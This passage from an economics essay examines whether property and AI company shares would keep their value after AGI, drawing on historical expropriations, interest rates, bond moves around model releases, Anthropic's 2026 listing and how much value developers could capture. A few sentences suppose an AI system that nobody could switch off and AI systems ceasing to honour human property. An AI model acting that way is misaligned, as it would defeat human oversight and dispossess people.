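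Shares can also survive an upheaval but lose most of their value. Bloomberg's *Blame WWII, But Emerging Markets Have Underperformed Since 1900* reports that Japanese shares lost 98% of their value between 1945 and 1949. An investor who kept them would have needed a fiftyfold rise to recover, which takes about 41 years at 10% a year. In Germany, the hyperinflation of 1922–23 destroyed the value of bonds. The government could pay its lenders in marks that bought almost nothing, so it did not need to cancel the bonds. OpenAI has warned of a similar problem, that it may be difficult to know what role money will play after AGI.

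A claim can also survive for some owners and fail for others. Investment Officer lists a second total loss for Russia in 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine. Russian companies kept operating and Russians could still trade shares in them, but most foreign investors could not sell theirs at any price. They still legally owned the shares but could do almost nothing with them.

These records can be used to estimate the yearly chance of losing everything, which growth theory cannot supply. Dimson and colleagues follow 35 markets for up to 126 years each, or at most 4,410 market-years. If Russia's two wipe-outs and China's were the only total losses among them, the chance was at least 0.07% a year, and an investor would have had about a 98% chance of getting through 30 years. But that figure averages thousands of ordinary years with a few revolutions, and shareholders who lived through the revolutions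 in Russia and China lost everything. The estimate is therefore a good guide to AGI only if its arrival would be more like an average year than like 1917.

### Landowners and railways

The industrial revolution is the best historical support for the worry that owners could keep their property and still fall behind. *capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* points out that European aristocrats went from dominating society to being minor players over 100 to 200 years, often without violence. They had started out controlling politics and owning most of the capital, which was land, at a time when factories, canals and railways needed huge investments. But land yielded roughly what it always had, while a factory could earn far more and its owner could build another, so industrialists who started with much less money overtook the landowners.

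Beren gives no measurements, and the record of American railways complicates the argument. It shows that shareholders can do very well while their industry shrinks to almost nothing relative to others. Railways fell from 63% of the value of the American stock market in 1900 to less than 1% today. Yet Dimson and colleagues found that railway shares have earned more since 1900 than the market as a whole and more than the newer technologies that competed with railways.

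Suppose a company earns 7% a year, pays all of it out as dividends and never grows. After 50 years it is the same size, but a shareholder who used every dividend to buy more of its shares would have about 29 times their original investment. Not every shareholder can do this, because someone has to sell the shares. Individuals who save can therefore keep up even when their class as a whole does not. Landowners who spent their rents on houses and horses would have fallen behind industrialists who reinvested. Beren's argument is strongest as a prediction about existing owners as a group.

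The railways also show how much investors' returns depend on politics. American railway shareholders beat the market, while holders of Chinese railway bonds from the same period were left with paper that was worthless as an investment.

### Where the comparison with AGI breaks down

Sorting the cases by what survived shows how often the claim and the family had different fates.

| Case | Legal claim | Claim's relative worth | Family's standing |
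|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmania | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Shares in Russia after 1917 | Lost | Lost | No figures |
| Land in China after 1949 | Lost | Lost | Partly kept, with grandchildren earning about 17% more |
| Enslaved people in the American South | Abolished | Lost | Regained by 1900 compared with other Southerners |
| Southern land after the Civil War | Mostly kept | Fell sharply | Fell compared with the North |
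| German bonds, 1922–23 | Kept on paper | Lost | No figures |
| American railway shares since 1900 | Kept | Rose for people who reinvested | No figures |
| Aristocratic land in the industrial revolution | Mostly kept | Fell | Faded over 100 to 200 years |

Families that kept their standing after losing their property did so largely through work. Planters' sons became merchants and mill owners, and the Chinese grandchildren's advantage is in their earnings. If AGI made human work nearly worthless, a good education or marriage into a well-connected family would do much less to help such families recover. Trammell and Patel make the same point about families that spend their fortunes after full automation.

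Everyone who seized property in these cases needed other people to work for them. Lenin had to retreat because peasants and traders had little reason to produce for a state that took what they made. Rulers whose machines did all the work could take human property without causing that kind of collapse in production. They might still hold back if their AI systems had property of their own to worry about, which is why Assadi wants to let AI systems own some. But the Russian case is not evidence that they would, because human workers' response forced Lenin to change course.

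Rulers who took property could also lose power. The Khmer Rouge tried to abolish all property in Cambodia, an attempt Assadi calls perhaps the most sustained ever, and did not give up when it proved disastrous. Vietnam invaded and drove them out in 1979. An army that obeyed one person, or an AI system that nobody could switch off, might never lose power in this way, so dispossessed owners could not count on outlasting it.

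In the past, investors could also protect themselves by owning assets in several countries. An investor with equal holdings in ten markets who lost everything in one would have lost a tenth of the total, which lowers the return by about 0.1 percentage points a year over a century. When an earlier edition of the yearbook by Dimson and colleagues added Austria, Russia and China to its world bond index, and counted Russian and Chinese bonds as total losses, the real return fell only from 1.75% to 1.70% a year. Owning assets in several countries worked because the revolutions happened in only some of them. It would not protect investors if AGI removed property rights everywhere at once.

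Owners facing AGI look safer in some ways than owners did in the Russian and Chinese revolutions. Lenin and Mao came to power with a doctrine that private ownership was wrong, while the people who now run AI companies hold large fortunes in shares. Fast growth might also make it cheap to honour existing claims. If output rose a hundredfold, honouring a claim equal to a tenth of today's output would cost 0.1% of the new total. Russia's new rulers had no such surplus in 1918, when they were fighting a civil war in a ruined economy.

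The historical evidence comes mostly from societies that survived their upheavals. Researchers can trace grandchildren only where families survived and someone kept records of them, and they can calculate returns only where someone recorded prices. An upheaval that left neither record would be missing from both kinds of study, so the evidence probably overstates how well owners fared.

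## What market prices and investors' choices reveal

Investors commit money based on what they think will happen, so the prices they pay are evidence of their expectations. But this evidence is hard to interpret, because people also pay less for an asset if they expect its returns to arrive when they no longer need the money.

### What a payoff is worth

The price of an asset depends on what it will pay in each possible future, how likely each future is, and how much an extra dollar will matter there. Economists write this as:

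Price = average over all futures of (M × payoff)

M is the usefulness of an extra dollar in that future compared with a dollar today. Economists call it the stochastic discount factor.

Suppose satisfaction grows with the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. An extra dollar then matters a hundredth as much to someone who has become 100 times richer. If AI shares return 100 times their price in a world where the investor is 100 times richer anyway, the investor values that return at 100 × 1/100 = 1, the same as breaking even in an unchanged world.

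The table applies the rule to an imaginary AI share, ignoring the investor's impatience.

| Future | Probability | Share pays | Value of an extra dollar (M) | Adds to price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes an ordinary industry | 40% | $150 | 1 | $60 |
| AGI arrives, ownership lasts, investor is 100 times richer | 30% | $10,000 | 0.01 | $30 |
| AGI arrives and someone takes the shares | 20% | $0 | Any | $0 |
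| Extinction | 10% | Irrelevant | 0 | $0 |

The share pays $3,060 on average, yet this investor should offer only $90, of which $60 is for the future in which AGI never arrives. If expropriation became ten percentage points more likely and lasting ownership ten points less likely, the price would fall by $10. If expropriation became ten points more likely and extinction ten points less likely, the price would stay at $90, so nobody could tell from the price whether investors feared expropriation or extinction more. A sceptic who was sure that AI would be an ordinary industry and expected the share to pay $90 would offer the same amount.

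The result also depends on who is buying. Someone who expected to lose their job to AGI and be no richer than today would count every dollar in full, so the share would be worth $3,060 to them. But people with large portfolios influence market prices far more than such employees do, and they already own shares that would make them rich after AGI.

### Reading AGI from interest rates

A share price reflects expectations about both the company and the world. A government bond pays a fixed sum, so its price depends mostly on M. The relevant measure is the real interest rate, the return after inflation.

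A person who lends money for a year gives up some spending now for more spending later. Three things make the repayment less attractive: impatience (ρ), economic growth (g), which leaves the lender richer and less in need of it, and the risk of dying first (δ). With logarithmic satisfaction, the lender is indifferent when:

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g) ÷ (1 − δ)

When the numbers are small, the real interest rate (r) is roughly the sum of impatience (ρ), growth (g) and the yearly risk of extinction (δ). Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, set impatience at 1%. Growth of 1% then gives a real rate of 2%, close to what rich countries have today. Growth of 30%, their threshold for transformative AI, gives 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would raise the 2% rate to about 7%.

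Interest rates should rise if investors expect AI to bring either abundance or extinction. Halperin explains in *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026) that people who expect to be rich or dead soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer higher rates to attract savings.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates using inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, so their yields measure real rates directly. Their data began in 1985 for Britain, 1991 for Canada, 1995 for Australia and 1999 for the United States. Higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They also used professional forecasts of inflation and growth from 89 countries, adjusting for the risk of government default. When forecasters raised their growth expectations, real rates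 tended to rise too. Chow and colleagues concede that the overlapping decades are not independent observations. None of the countries grew at close to 30% a year.

In an online essay of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI within that time, so either it was further off or markets were badly wrong. Real rates have since risen. Halperin put the 30-year American rate at 2.75% in March 2026, the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. The ten-year rate was 2.91% on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

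These rates are consistent with a higher chance of AGI than they appear to be. Investors value a bond almost entirely for what it pays in futures where an extra dollar is still useful. The table starts from a normal rate of 2% and adds a chance of extinction or complete abundance before the bond pays.

| Chance of extinction or abundance before the bond pays | Ten-year real rate | 30-year real rate |
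|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 20% | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 8.9% | 4.3% |
| 90% | 25% | 9.7% |

A one-in-five chance of complete abundance within 30 years raises the 30-year interest rate by only 0.7 percentage points. Explosive growth would have nearly the same effect, since 30 years of 30% annual growth would make people about 2,600 times richer.

If the normal rate were 2%, a 30-year rate of 2.75% would fit a 20% chance of abundance or extinction within 30 years, and a ten-year rate of 2.91% would fit about a 9% chance within ten. Economists cannot estimate the normal rate to within a percentage point, so these probabilities are only illustrative. Still, the ten-year rate is hard to reconcile with confident predictions of rapid change. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project gives a 35–65% chance that AI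 will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. Automating office work need not bring abundance or extinction by 2036, but someone who gave even odds that it would should expect a ten-year rate near 9%.

That person could also bet on it by borrowing for 30 years at today's rate or by selling long bonds short. If the 30-year real rate rose from 2.75% to 4.3%, a bond with a single payment in 30 years would lose about 36% of its value. The bettor would profit when other investors changed their minds, which could happen years before AGI, while money was still useful. This chance to profit early is the best reason to take low rates seriously, although someone who made the bet too soon could run out of money before rates rose.

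Chow and colleagues note other reasons growth might not raise rates. If people care mainly about how their spending compares with their neighbours', a boom that enriches everyone gives them no reason to save less. New goods could also keep extra money valuable, as Trammell argues. And if AI created a real risk of becoming poorer, people might save more as a precaution and push rates down.

Rates can also rise for reasons unrelated to growth after AGI. The ten-year US Treasury yield, not adjusted for inflation, was 5.056% on December 3. More (2026), in *US Treasury yields fall as 10-year stays above 5%*, connects its recent movements with oil prices, jobs data and the next decision by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A German market report, *US-Staatsanleihen* (2026), says the yield rose 0.99 percentage points over the past year and that companies and the government are competing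 for the same investors' money. AI companies have borrowed heavily to build data centres. According to CNA's *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026), they had issued about $466 billion of bonds so far in 2026, more than four times the previous year's pace. This borrowing would raise rates even if nobody expected AGI.

### Bond yields around model releases

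One way to separate AI's effect on interest rates from other influences is to look at how bond yields move when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, examined how yields moved when AI companies released major models. The July 2026 update covers 30 release dates for Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. If investors took the releases as a sign of faster growth, yields should have risen.

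Bond yields fell around AI model releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because outside testers often see a model early.

Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls with movements around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. After adjusting for the number of bonds they tested, they found that a movement as large as the one from 15 trading days before a release to 15 after would arise by chance about 4% of the time. For a window of 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%, too high to rule out chance.

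They also sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts events. Forecasters brought forward their expected date for general AI around 17 releases, and yields fell clearly. Forecasters pushed the date back around the other 13, and yields changed little. The falls around the 17 stayed statistically significant when any single release was removed, but not when certain sets of two or three were removed.

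Under the simplest model, which treats everyone as one typical consumer, each release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of extinction or abundance by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the lost growth would total 1.47 points a year, most of what rich countries normally have. Andrews and Farboodi find these numbers surprisingly large and the model implausibly restrictive.

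They tested one part of this directly by comparing ordinary and inflation-linked bonds due on the same date. If investors had changed their minds only about extinction or abundance, both kinds of bond would have gained in the same proportion, because both are worthless in those futures. At long maturities, ordinary bonds gained more, so something else must have changed, possibly expected inflation.

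Other explanations allow yields to fall while growth expectations rise. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI raises growth from 2% to 11%, while the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. This can happen if AI shifts income towards shareholders, leaving the people who set the price of bonds with less to spend in future and more reason to save. The economist Ricardo Caballero similarly argues that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and that they drive down rates by saving so much of what they gain.

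The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* also questions whether falling yields mean lower expected growth. Its explanation, developed by Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron, is that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi found no matching change in the cost of insuring against an American default, which is evidence against this explanation, though not decisive.

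Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developer can run or license, and rose around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. One possible reason is that investors expect the gains from closed models to go to a few owners and the gains from open ones to spread. That would fit Maresca's model, in which ownership matters a great deal after AGI and low interest rates are no evidence against it.

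The releases had no clear effect on the S&P 500 or on shares in the chip maker Nvidia. *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?* (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) examines the natural rate, the real short-term interest rate that would prevail once temporary disturbances had passed. Estimates of this rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, but they fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day windows around AI news. Government budget news accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings for none of it. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

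AI companies are investing as if they expected a boom. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model that estimates how much growth would justify this spending. In its moderate scenario, AI's share of the American economy grows from roughly 3% to 8% by 2030. Interest rates rise only moderately, because people save heavily in case the boom doesn't come. But companies may be overbuilding, or spending to keep rivals from winning, in which case their spending would overstate what they expect to earn.

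### Buying shares from a company that warns of catastrophe

Anthropic's shares opened on November 19, 2026 at $111.50, 34% above the offer price, and closed at $97.17. The National reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. According to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026), around half of the institutions that applied received no shares, and investors traded $86 billion worth on the first day, more than the offering had raised. The prospectus had warned of existential risk and told buyers not to see their investment in "purely transactional terms".

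A first-day rise mostly shows that the banks set the offer price below what eager buyers would pay. The closing price is more informative because it was 23% above $79, the value per share that PitchBook, a financial data company, had estimated. But investors could have paid that much because they were optimistic about ordinary profits over the next ten years, without having any view about AGI.

Buyers can also disagree about the warnings and still act sensibly. According to a column in The Business Times, investors will profit if the fears are exaggerated, and nothing will matter if the fears are right. As Mowshowitz noted of Anthropic's shares and bonds, extinction gives an investor no reason to prefer one asset to another.

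A higher chance of extinction does give people a reason to spend instead of investing. Suppose the chance of extinction in that table rose from 10% to 55% and the other futures kept their relative odds. Relative to spending today, the share's price would fall from $90 to $45, and the price of any other asset that paid only in the future would also halve. Because these prices would all fall by the same proportion, an investor who only compared AI shares with other shares would see no sign of the change. The higher risk would affect interest rates, but a greater chance of abundance would affect them in the same way.

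We can therefore learn almost nothing from prices about futures in which money is worthless. People who expect extinction or paradise can't profit from an asset that pays out only in that future, because the money would be useless to them. The column's argument leaves out the possibility that people survive and still need money, but AI systems or governments no longer honour shares. Buyers would then regret their purchase. Investors who feared this would pay less for shares, but an outsider could easily mistake their caution for doubts about Anthropic's profits.

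Confident belief in AGI need not raise share prices in general, either. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to raise the dividends of an index fund, but accept that its price may fall. A simple valuation rule divides next year's dividend by the interest rate minus the dividend's growth rate. If a share will pay $2 next year, growth is 1% and the interest rate is 3%, its price is $2 ÷ 0.02 = $100. If growth jumps to 30% and the usefulness of an extra dollar falls with the square of wealth, the interest rate rises to 61% and the price falls to $2 ÷ 0.31, or about $6.45. If that usefulness falls only in proportion to wealth (logarithmic satisfaction), the interest rate rises by as much as growth does and the price doesn't change.

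Many people own AI shares through index funds without having chosen them. About 44% of the value of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does, according to Marta Khomyn, a finance academic writing for CNA. She argues that disclosing a risk helps only when investors can price it and choose to avoid it, and that they can do neither with AI. Automatic investments in index funds also push up AI share prices, whatever investors think about AGI.

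### Galaxies and retirement

Aschenbrenner is unusual because his personal plans depend on property surviving AGI and extending into space. According to a profile in The Currency, he told friends at San Francisco dinner parties for several years that he wanted to buy galaxies.

The pricing rule explains this, because someone who wants galaxies could use every extra dollar. With M equal to 1 in every future where he survives, the $90 share would be worth $3,060 to him even if he gave lasting ownership only the 30% chance in the table. His enthusiasm is therefore better evidence of what he wants than of how likely he thinks property is to survive.

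In a Moonshots podcast interview, which The Singju Post (2026) dates to January 6, 2026, Elon Musk told ordinary savers, "Don't worry about squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years," adding, "It won't matter" (Fortune, 2026). He admitted to being more optimistic than most people. *Elon Musk says money 'will stop being relevant' in the future* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he was still predicting this five months later, when SpaceX went public and he became the world's first trillionaire. Musk risks little by following his own advice, because an extra dollar already means almost nothing to him.

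For someone who does need a pension, the advice is right only if the future Musk predicts is nearly certain. Imagine a person who earns $100 during the working half of adult life and must live on savings in the other half, with no interest and with satisfaction that rises with the logarithm of spending. If p is the chance that savings will still matter, the best amount to save is 100 × p ÷ (1 + p). That is $50 if savings are certain to matter. It is $23 if there is a 70% chance that they won't, whether because of abundance, extinction or expropriation, and $9 if that chance is 90%.

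Workers who expect AGI to replace their wages but leave ownership intact have reason to save more than they do now. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households that build up savings before AGI arrives because their wealth at that point determines how much AI labour they control afterwards. Trammell and Patel's advice to save early rests on a similar worry. Someone who expects AGI could therefore reasonably save almost nothing if they think everyone will share in the abundance, or almost everything if they think only owners will.

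Saving unnecessarily is also a less serious mistake than failing to save. If Musk is right, a cautious saver will have missed some holidays and a better car, but if he is wrong, someone who took his advice at 45 could reach 65 with only a state pension.

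## How much of AGI's value a developer could capture

Even if property rights survive AGI, an AI company's shares will be worth only as much as the value the company manages to keep. Customers, rivals, chip makers and governments would all want part of that value. A developer trying to capture it may have any of three aims.

| Aim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Revenue before AGI | Customers pay more than the service costs, and investors cover the losses until then |
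| A residual claim on the economy after AGI | People keep AI under control, someone enforces shareholders' claims, and rivals do not compete the profits away |
| Control over what happens | The AI obeys the developer, and no government or equally capable rival can overrule it |

A company can achieve one of these without the others. It might earn $100 billion a year until AGI arrives and then lose everything to a government takeover, or it might control the most capable AI in the world and give its services away. Control does not depend on courts, because people whose AI can enforce their wishes do not need legal ownership.

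People in the industry sometimes shift from talking about revenue to talking about control without noticing. In *What if AI succeeds but OpenAI fails?*, Smith (2026) describes asking current and former OpenAI staff about the company's high running costs and the risk that AI models become interchangeable. They replied that none of this mattered because OpenAI would reach AGI first. Smith compares their reasoning to Pascal's Wager, the argument that a small chance of an infinite reward justifies any finite sacrifice, and doubts that investors such as Nvidia and Amazon are relying on it.

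### What investors are paying for

Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, calculated how much revenue OpenAI and Anthropic would need to justify their valuations in private funding rounds, which were $852 billion for OpenAI in March 2026 and $965 billion for Anthropic in May. He assumed that revenue would grow at a steady rate for ten years, while the margin left as cash after all costs, taxes and investment rose from −10% to 25%. He then solved for the growth rate at which all future cash, discounted at 15% a year, equalled the valuation. OpenAI would need $1.32 trillion of revenue in year ten and Anthropic $1.47 trillion. With a 10% discount rate and a 40% margin, they would need $347 billion and $386 billion.

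Most of the value in this calculation comes even later, after year ten. In the harder case, OpenAI would have about $330 billion of cash left over in year ten. If that amount then grew 2% a year for ever, it would be worth 330 × 1.02 ÷ (0.15 − 0.02), or about $2.6 trillion, in year ten. That is about $640 billion today, or three quarters of OpenAI's valuation. An investor who expects AGI within ten years therefore can't justify the share price by revenue before AGI alone. If profits stopped when AGI arrived in year ten, the shares would be worth about a quarter of their price.

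The companies' revenue is growing fast but is still small compared with what they may need. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $67 billion a year at that pace, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz. In 2025 it lost more than $8 billion from operations on revenue of about $4.6 billion. OpenAI reportedly expects to spend $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030. When Peterson put losses of that size into his model, the revenue OpenAI would need in year ten rose to $1.63 trillion.

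Developers could earn money from more than selling access to their models, but those other businesses have limits too. Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms, generates about $10.9 billion of spare cash a year, roughly a thirtieth of what either developer would need in the harder case. In scientific work, the profit may go to whoever owns the laboratory. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments that Ginkgo Bioworks ran in its automated laboratory, and together they cut the cost of producing one protein by 40%. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and neither company has disclosed whether OpenAI receives a royalty.

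### What innovators have usually kept

The best-known estimate of how much of an innovation's value the innovator keeps comes from the economist William Nordhaus. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004) summarises his method. An innovator that finds a cheaper way to make something may keep the gain as higher profits, with prices hardly changing, but if rivals copy the innovation, prices fall and buyers get the gain. Nordhaus counted only profit above the normal return on investment and risk as the innovator's gain.

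His model depends on how fast innovation raises productivity, how much of each new gain the innovator keeps in the first year, and how quickly that share shrinks as patents expire and imitators arrive. If innovation raised productivity 2% a year, and innovators at first kept half of each gain but lost a tenth of their extra profit every year, new gains would add 1% of sales to extra profit each year. Extra profit would then level off at 10% of sales, where the yearly loss equals the yearly addition.

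Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American nonfarm business between 1948 and 2001 kept 7% of the gain from an innovation in the first year, and that this share shrank by 20% a year. At that rate, they would keep less than 1% after ten years, while everyone else went on benefiting. Over the whole life of an innovation, he estimated, they captured about 2.2% of its value to society.

Nordhaus used this to explain part of the dotcom bubble. Between 1995 and 2000, computer, software and telecoms companies gained roughly $6 trillion in value. He calculated that a sudden jump in their productivity growth could justify a rise of that size if innovators kept 90% of the gains. With his own estimates, the jump would justify only $400 billion.

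The 2.2% is an average, and the share varies widely between industries. Weather forecasters can keep almost nothing because their knowledge is public, while drug companies with strong patents may keep a large part. Nordhaus saw signs that the figure was lower in computing and software, where information costs a lot to produce and little to copy. But the average leaves out the ordinary return on investment, which an AI developer that owned data centres would also earn.

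A developer that captured only a small share of AGI's value could still make a fortune. In Peterson's harder case, OpenAI and Anthropic together would need about $700 billion of cash a year. If all of it were extra profit and they kept 2.2% of the value they created, they would have to create about $32 trillion a year, more than a quarter of world output. At 7%, the figure would be $10 trillion. Both figures are higher than necessary, because part of the cash would be an ordinary return on chips and buildings. Gains this large would be extraordinary for almost any other technology, but perhaps not for AGI, because workers around the world earn something like $60 trillion a year.

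### Why a close rival limits the price

A developer can charge only for its advantage over the next best option. Suppose its model does a legal job worth $1,000 to the client, and a rival's model does a slightly worse job, worth $900, for $10. The client would gain $890 by choosing the rival, so the leader can charge at most $110. If the rival's work were worth $990, the limit would fall to $20, even though AI would be creating as much value as before.

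Developers' leads have been short so far. *Inside OpenAI's unit economics* (2026) estimates that OpenAI spent more on research and development in the four months before GPT-5 than it earned in gross profit during the four months GPT-5 was its leading product. It adds that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months, and compares such models to infrastructure that wears out very quickly. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI and others in the third quarter of 2026 and regained the lead with Claude Opus 5.5.

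Prices have fallen as well. Korinek (2025) noted that the price of GPT-4's tokens, the fragments of text by which developers bill their customers, fell more than 80% in just over a year. Peterson cites more recent figures from the cloud company Vercel. Customers on its platform used nearly twice as many OpenAI tokens in July 2026 as in June, but the total value of those tokens at list prices rose only about 15%. The average token therefore cost about 40% less than a month earlier, because of price cuts or because customers had moved to cheaper models. Open-weight models accounted for 29% of the platform's volume in Vercel's July report.

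*The AGI Windfall Mirage*, a blog post, applies the same reasoning to AGI and argues that models will become interchangeable commodities. If three developers reached AGI within a few months of each other, they would undercut one another until the price approached the cost of computing, and employers and their customers would keep most of the value of white-collar work. According to the post, many laboratory heads and investors assume instead that the first developer to reach AGI will collect roughly all of that value, about $9 trillion a year in the United States.

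### Whether one developer could stay ahead

AI that improves AI could make a short lead much more valuable. If capability doubles every year, a developer three months ahead has a system about 19% more capable than its rival's. If AI did the research and capability doubled every month, the same lead would make its system eight times as capable. Anthropic's prospectus treats "closing the loop" in this way as the core of its business plan, in Mowshowitz's reading, and warns that the company will lose to rivals if it doesn't manage it.

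But the rival would also speed up once its own AI reached that point. And an eightfold advantage is worth little on jobs that both systems already do well, because a correct tax return can't be made more accurate. To gain much from its advantage, the leader would need jobs that only its own system could do.

A developer might profit more by keeping its best system to itself. If it used AGI to design drugs, it would earn the profits on the drugs, and no rival could take those profits merely by selling access to a similar model. Some developers are already moving in this direction. Isomorphic Labs, a company spun out of Google DeepMind, has its own drug candidates, and Anthropic reportedly bought the biotech company Coefficient Bio in 2026. But drugs also need trials, approval and factories, and the companies that provide these would demand a share of the profits. A rival with its own AGI could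 also design a competing drug.

Scarce chips could keep prices high even if several developers had AGI, since a developer can't undercut a competitor without enough computing power to serve that competitor's customers. Chip owners would get most of the benefit, and Anthropic rents much of its computing power from companies that could become its competitors, including some cloud companies that offer rival models. In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through the online marketplaces of cloud companies, which took about 16% of those sales in fees.

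Chip companies might not keep the gain either. The forum post *Finance and AI Timelines* argues that AGI would make Nvidia worthless because AI could design chips. It adds that a manufacturer such as TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, might still be necessary. Korinek expects value to go to whatever becomes the next bottleneck, and names land, raw materials and perhaps energy as candidates in NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*. A developer could therefore hold a permanent lead in AI and still pay much of its income to landowners and power companies.

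Economies of scale are another possible source of a lasting lead. If training a model costs $10 billion, a company with 100 million customers has to recover $100 from each, while one with 10 million has to recover $1,000. *Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues that training costs exclude most organisations and that leading developers expect the winner to take most of the market. The cost may rise much further. According to Wachter, Amodei has envisioned the industry spending "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure.

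High costs limit the number of leading developers, but not necessarily to one. Several companies have already paid these costs, and some have other profitable businesses that can cover losses for years. Two or three survivors might keep prices well above cost without any of them dominating. An early lead also doesn't guarantee survival, and Smith gives the examples of Yahoo on the internet and BlackBerry and Nokia in smartphones.

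In 2025 and 2026, a few developers seem to have overtaken one another every few months. This is good evidence about competition while AI systems still needed many human researchers, but weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did the research. A developer could reasonably hope that self-improving AI would give it a decisive lead, but current profit margins don't show that it will.

### Valuing AGI in quadrillions

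Some estimates of AGI's value are so large that even a tiny portion would exceed the value of any existing company. Korinek used standard economic models to estimate that AGI could be worth between $1,250 trillion and $71,000 trillion worldwide, according to Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete. That is 2.5 to 142 times all the wealth in the world today. Lovely adds that under Korinek's assumptions about OpenAI's share, the company would be worth $30.9 trillion.

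A valuation of this kind adds up gains over all future years, so it depends heavily on how fast the gains grow relative to the discount rate. If AGI produced $50 trillion of extra income a year, a little less than the world's total wages, its value would be $50 trillion divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate.

| Discount rate | Growth of the gain | Value of AGI |
|---|---|---|
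| 10% | 1% | $0.6 quadrillion |
| 5% | 1% | $1.25 quadrillion |
| 5% | 4% | $5 quadrillion |
| 5% | 4.9% | $50 quadrillion |

These rows are an illustration, not Korinek's calculation, but they show how easily such a wide range can arise even when the yearly gain is the same. The largest values also depend on keeping the discount rate at 5% while growth speeds up. If interest rates rose with growth, as Chow and colleagues expect, much of the increase would disappear.

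OpenAI's $30.9 trillion is about 2.5% of Korinek's lower estimate of AGI's value and 0.04% of his higher one. If innovators kept Nordhaus's average of 2.2%, all developers combined would capture about $27.5 trillion at the lower estimate, less than OpenAI alone would need. At the higher estimate, OpenAI would need only about a fiftieth of the share innovators usually keep.

The total also depends on how much work AI can do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compares a modest, a substantial and an extreme scenario. In the modest one, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by 2030.

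Mowshowitz calls the $30.9 trillion calculation "deeply silly", partly because each further dollar of profit is worth less than the one before. But he also thinks that most of OpenAI's profit, averaged over its possible futures, comes from profits above $1 trillion. If OpenAI had a 95% chance of earning $500 billion in total and a 5% chance of earning $30 trillion, its average profit would be about $2 trillion, and nearly three quarters of that would come from profits above $1 trillion in the unlikely case. Much of what investors pay for would then depend on the futures in which taxes, expropriation and doubts about money are most serious.

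### Whether capture makes sense as a goal

A developer that wants to influence how AGI turns out needs money long before AGI exists. OpenAI's charter, quoted in *Not for Private Gain* (2025), states that the company must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" because policy work and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Even if money stops mattering after AGI, revenue before then pays for chips and researchers, and a company with large revenue can expect governments to listen to it when they write the rules.

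Levine, the Bloomberg columnist, imagined such a plan succeeding. In his story, OpenAI builds a benevolent superintelligence, pays investors their capped returns, and then solves all of humanity's problems, which ends capitalism. The investors receive everything the contract promised, but the money soon stops being useful. This outcome is ideal for OpenAI's nonprofit board, but it works for the investors only if they can spend the money before then or if they mainly wanted the superintelligence.

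Raising money can also make it harder to pursue the purpose it was raised for. Anthropic's non-cancellable computing contracts come to around $41 billion a year, or about 60% of its annualized third-quarter revenue, so a long pause for safety would be very expensive. In 2021, Altman told the journalist Ezra Klein that OpenAI had been nervous about "the incentive for unlimited profit, where more is always better". OpenAI has since given up the profit cap that was meant to limit this incentive. Khomyn argues in CNA that each laboratory collects the rewards of moving fast but bears only a fraction of the harm if something goes wrong.

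A developer that pursues capture as an end in itself faces a further problem, because other people become less willing to honour a claim as it grows. The table illustrates this with invented percentages.

| Part of world income the company claims | Chance that others honour the claim | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 0.95% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |
| 50% | 5% | 2.5% |

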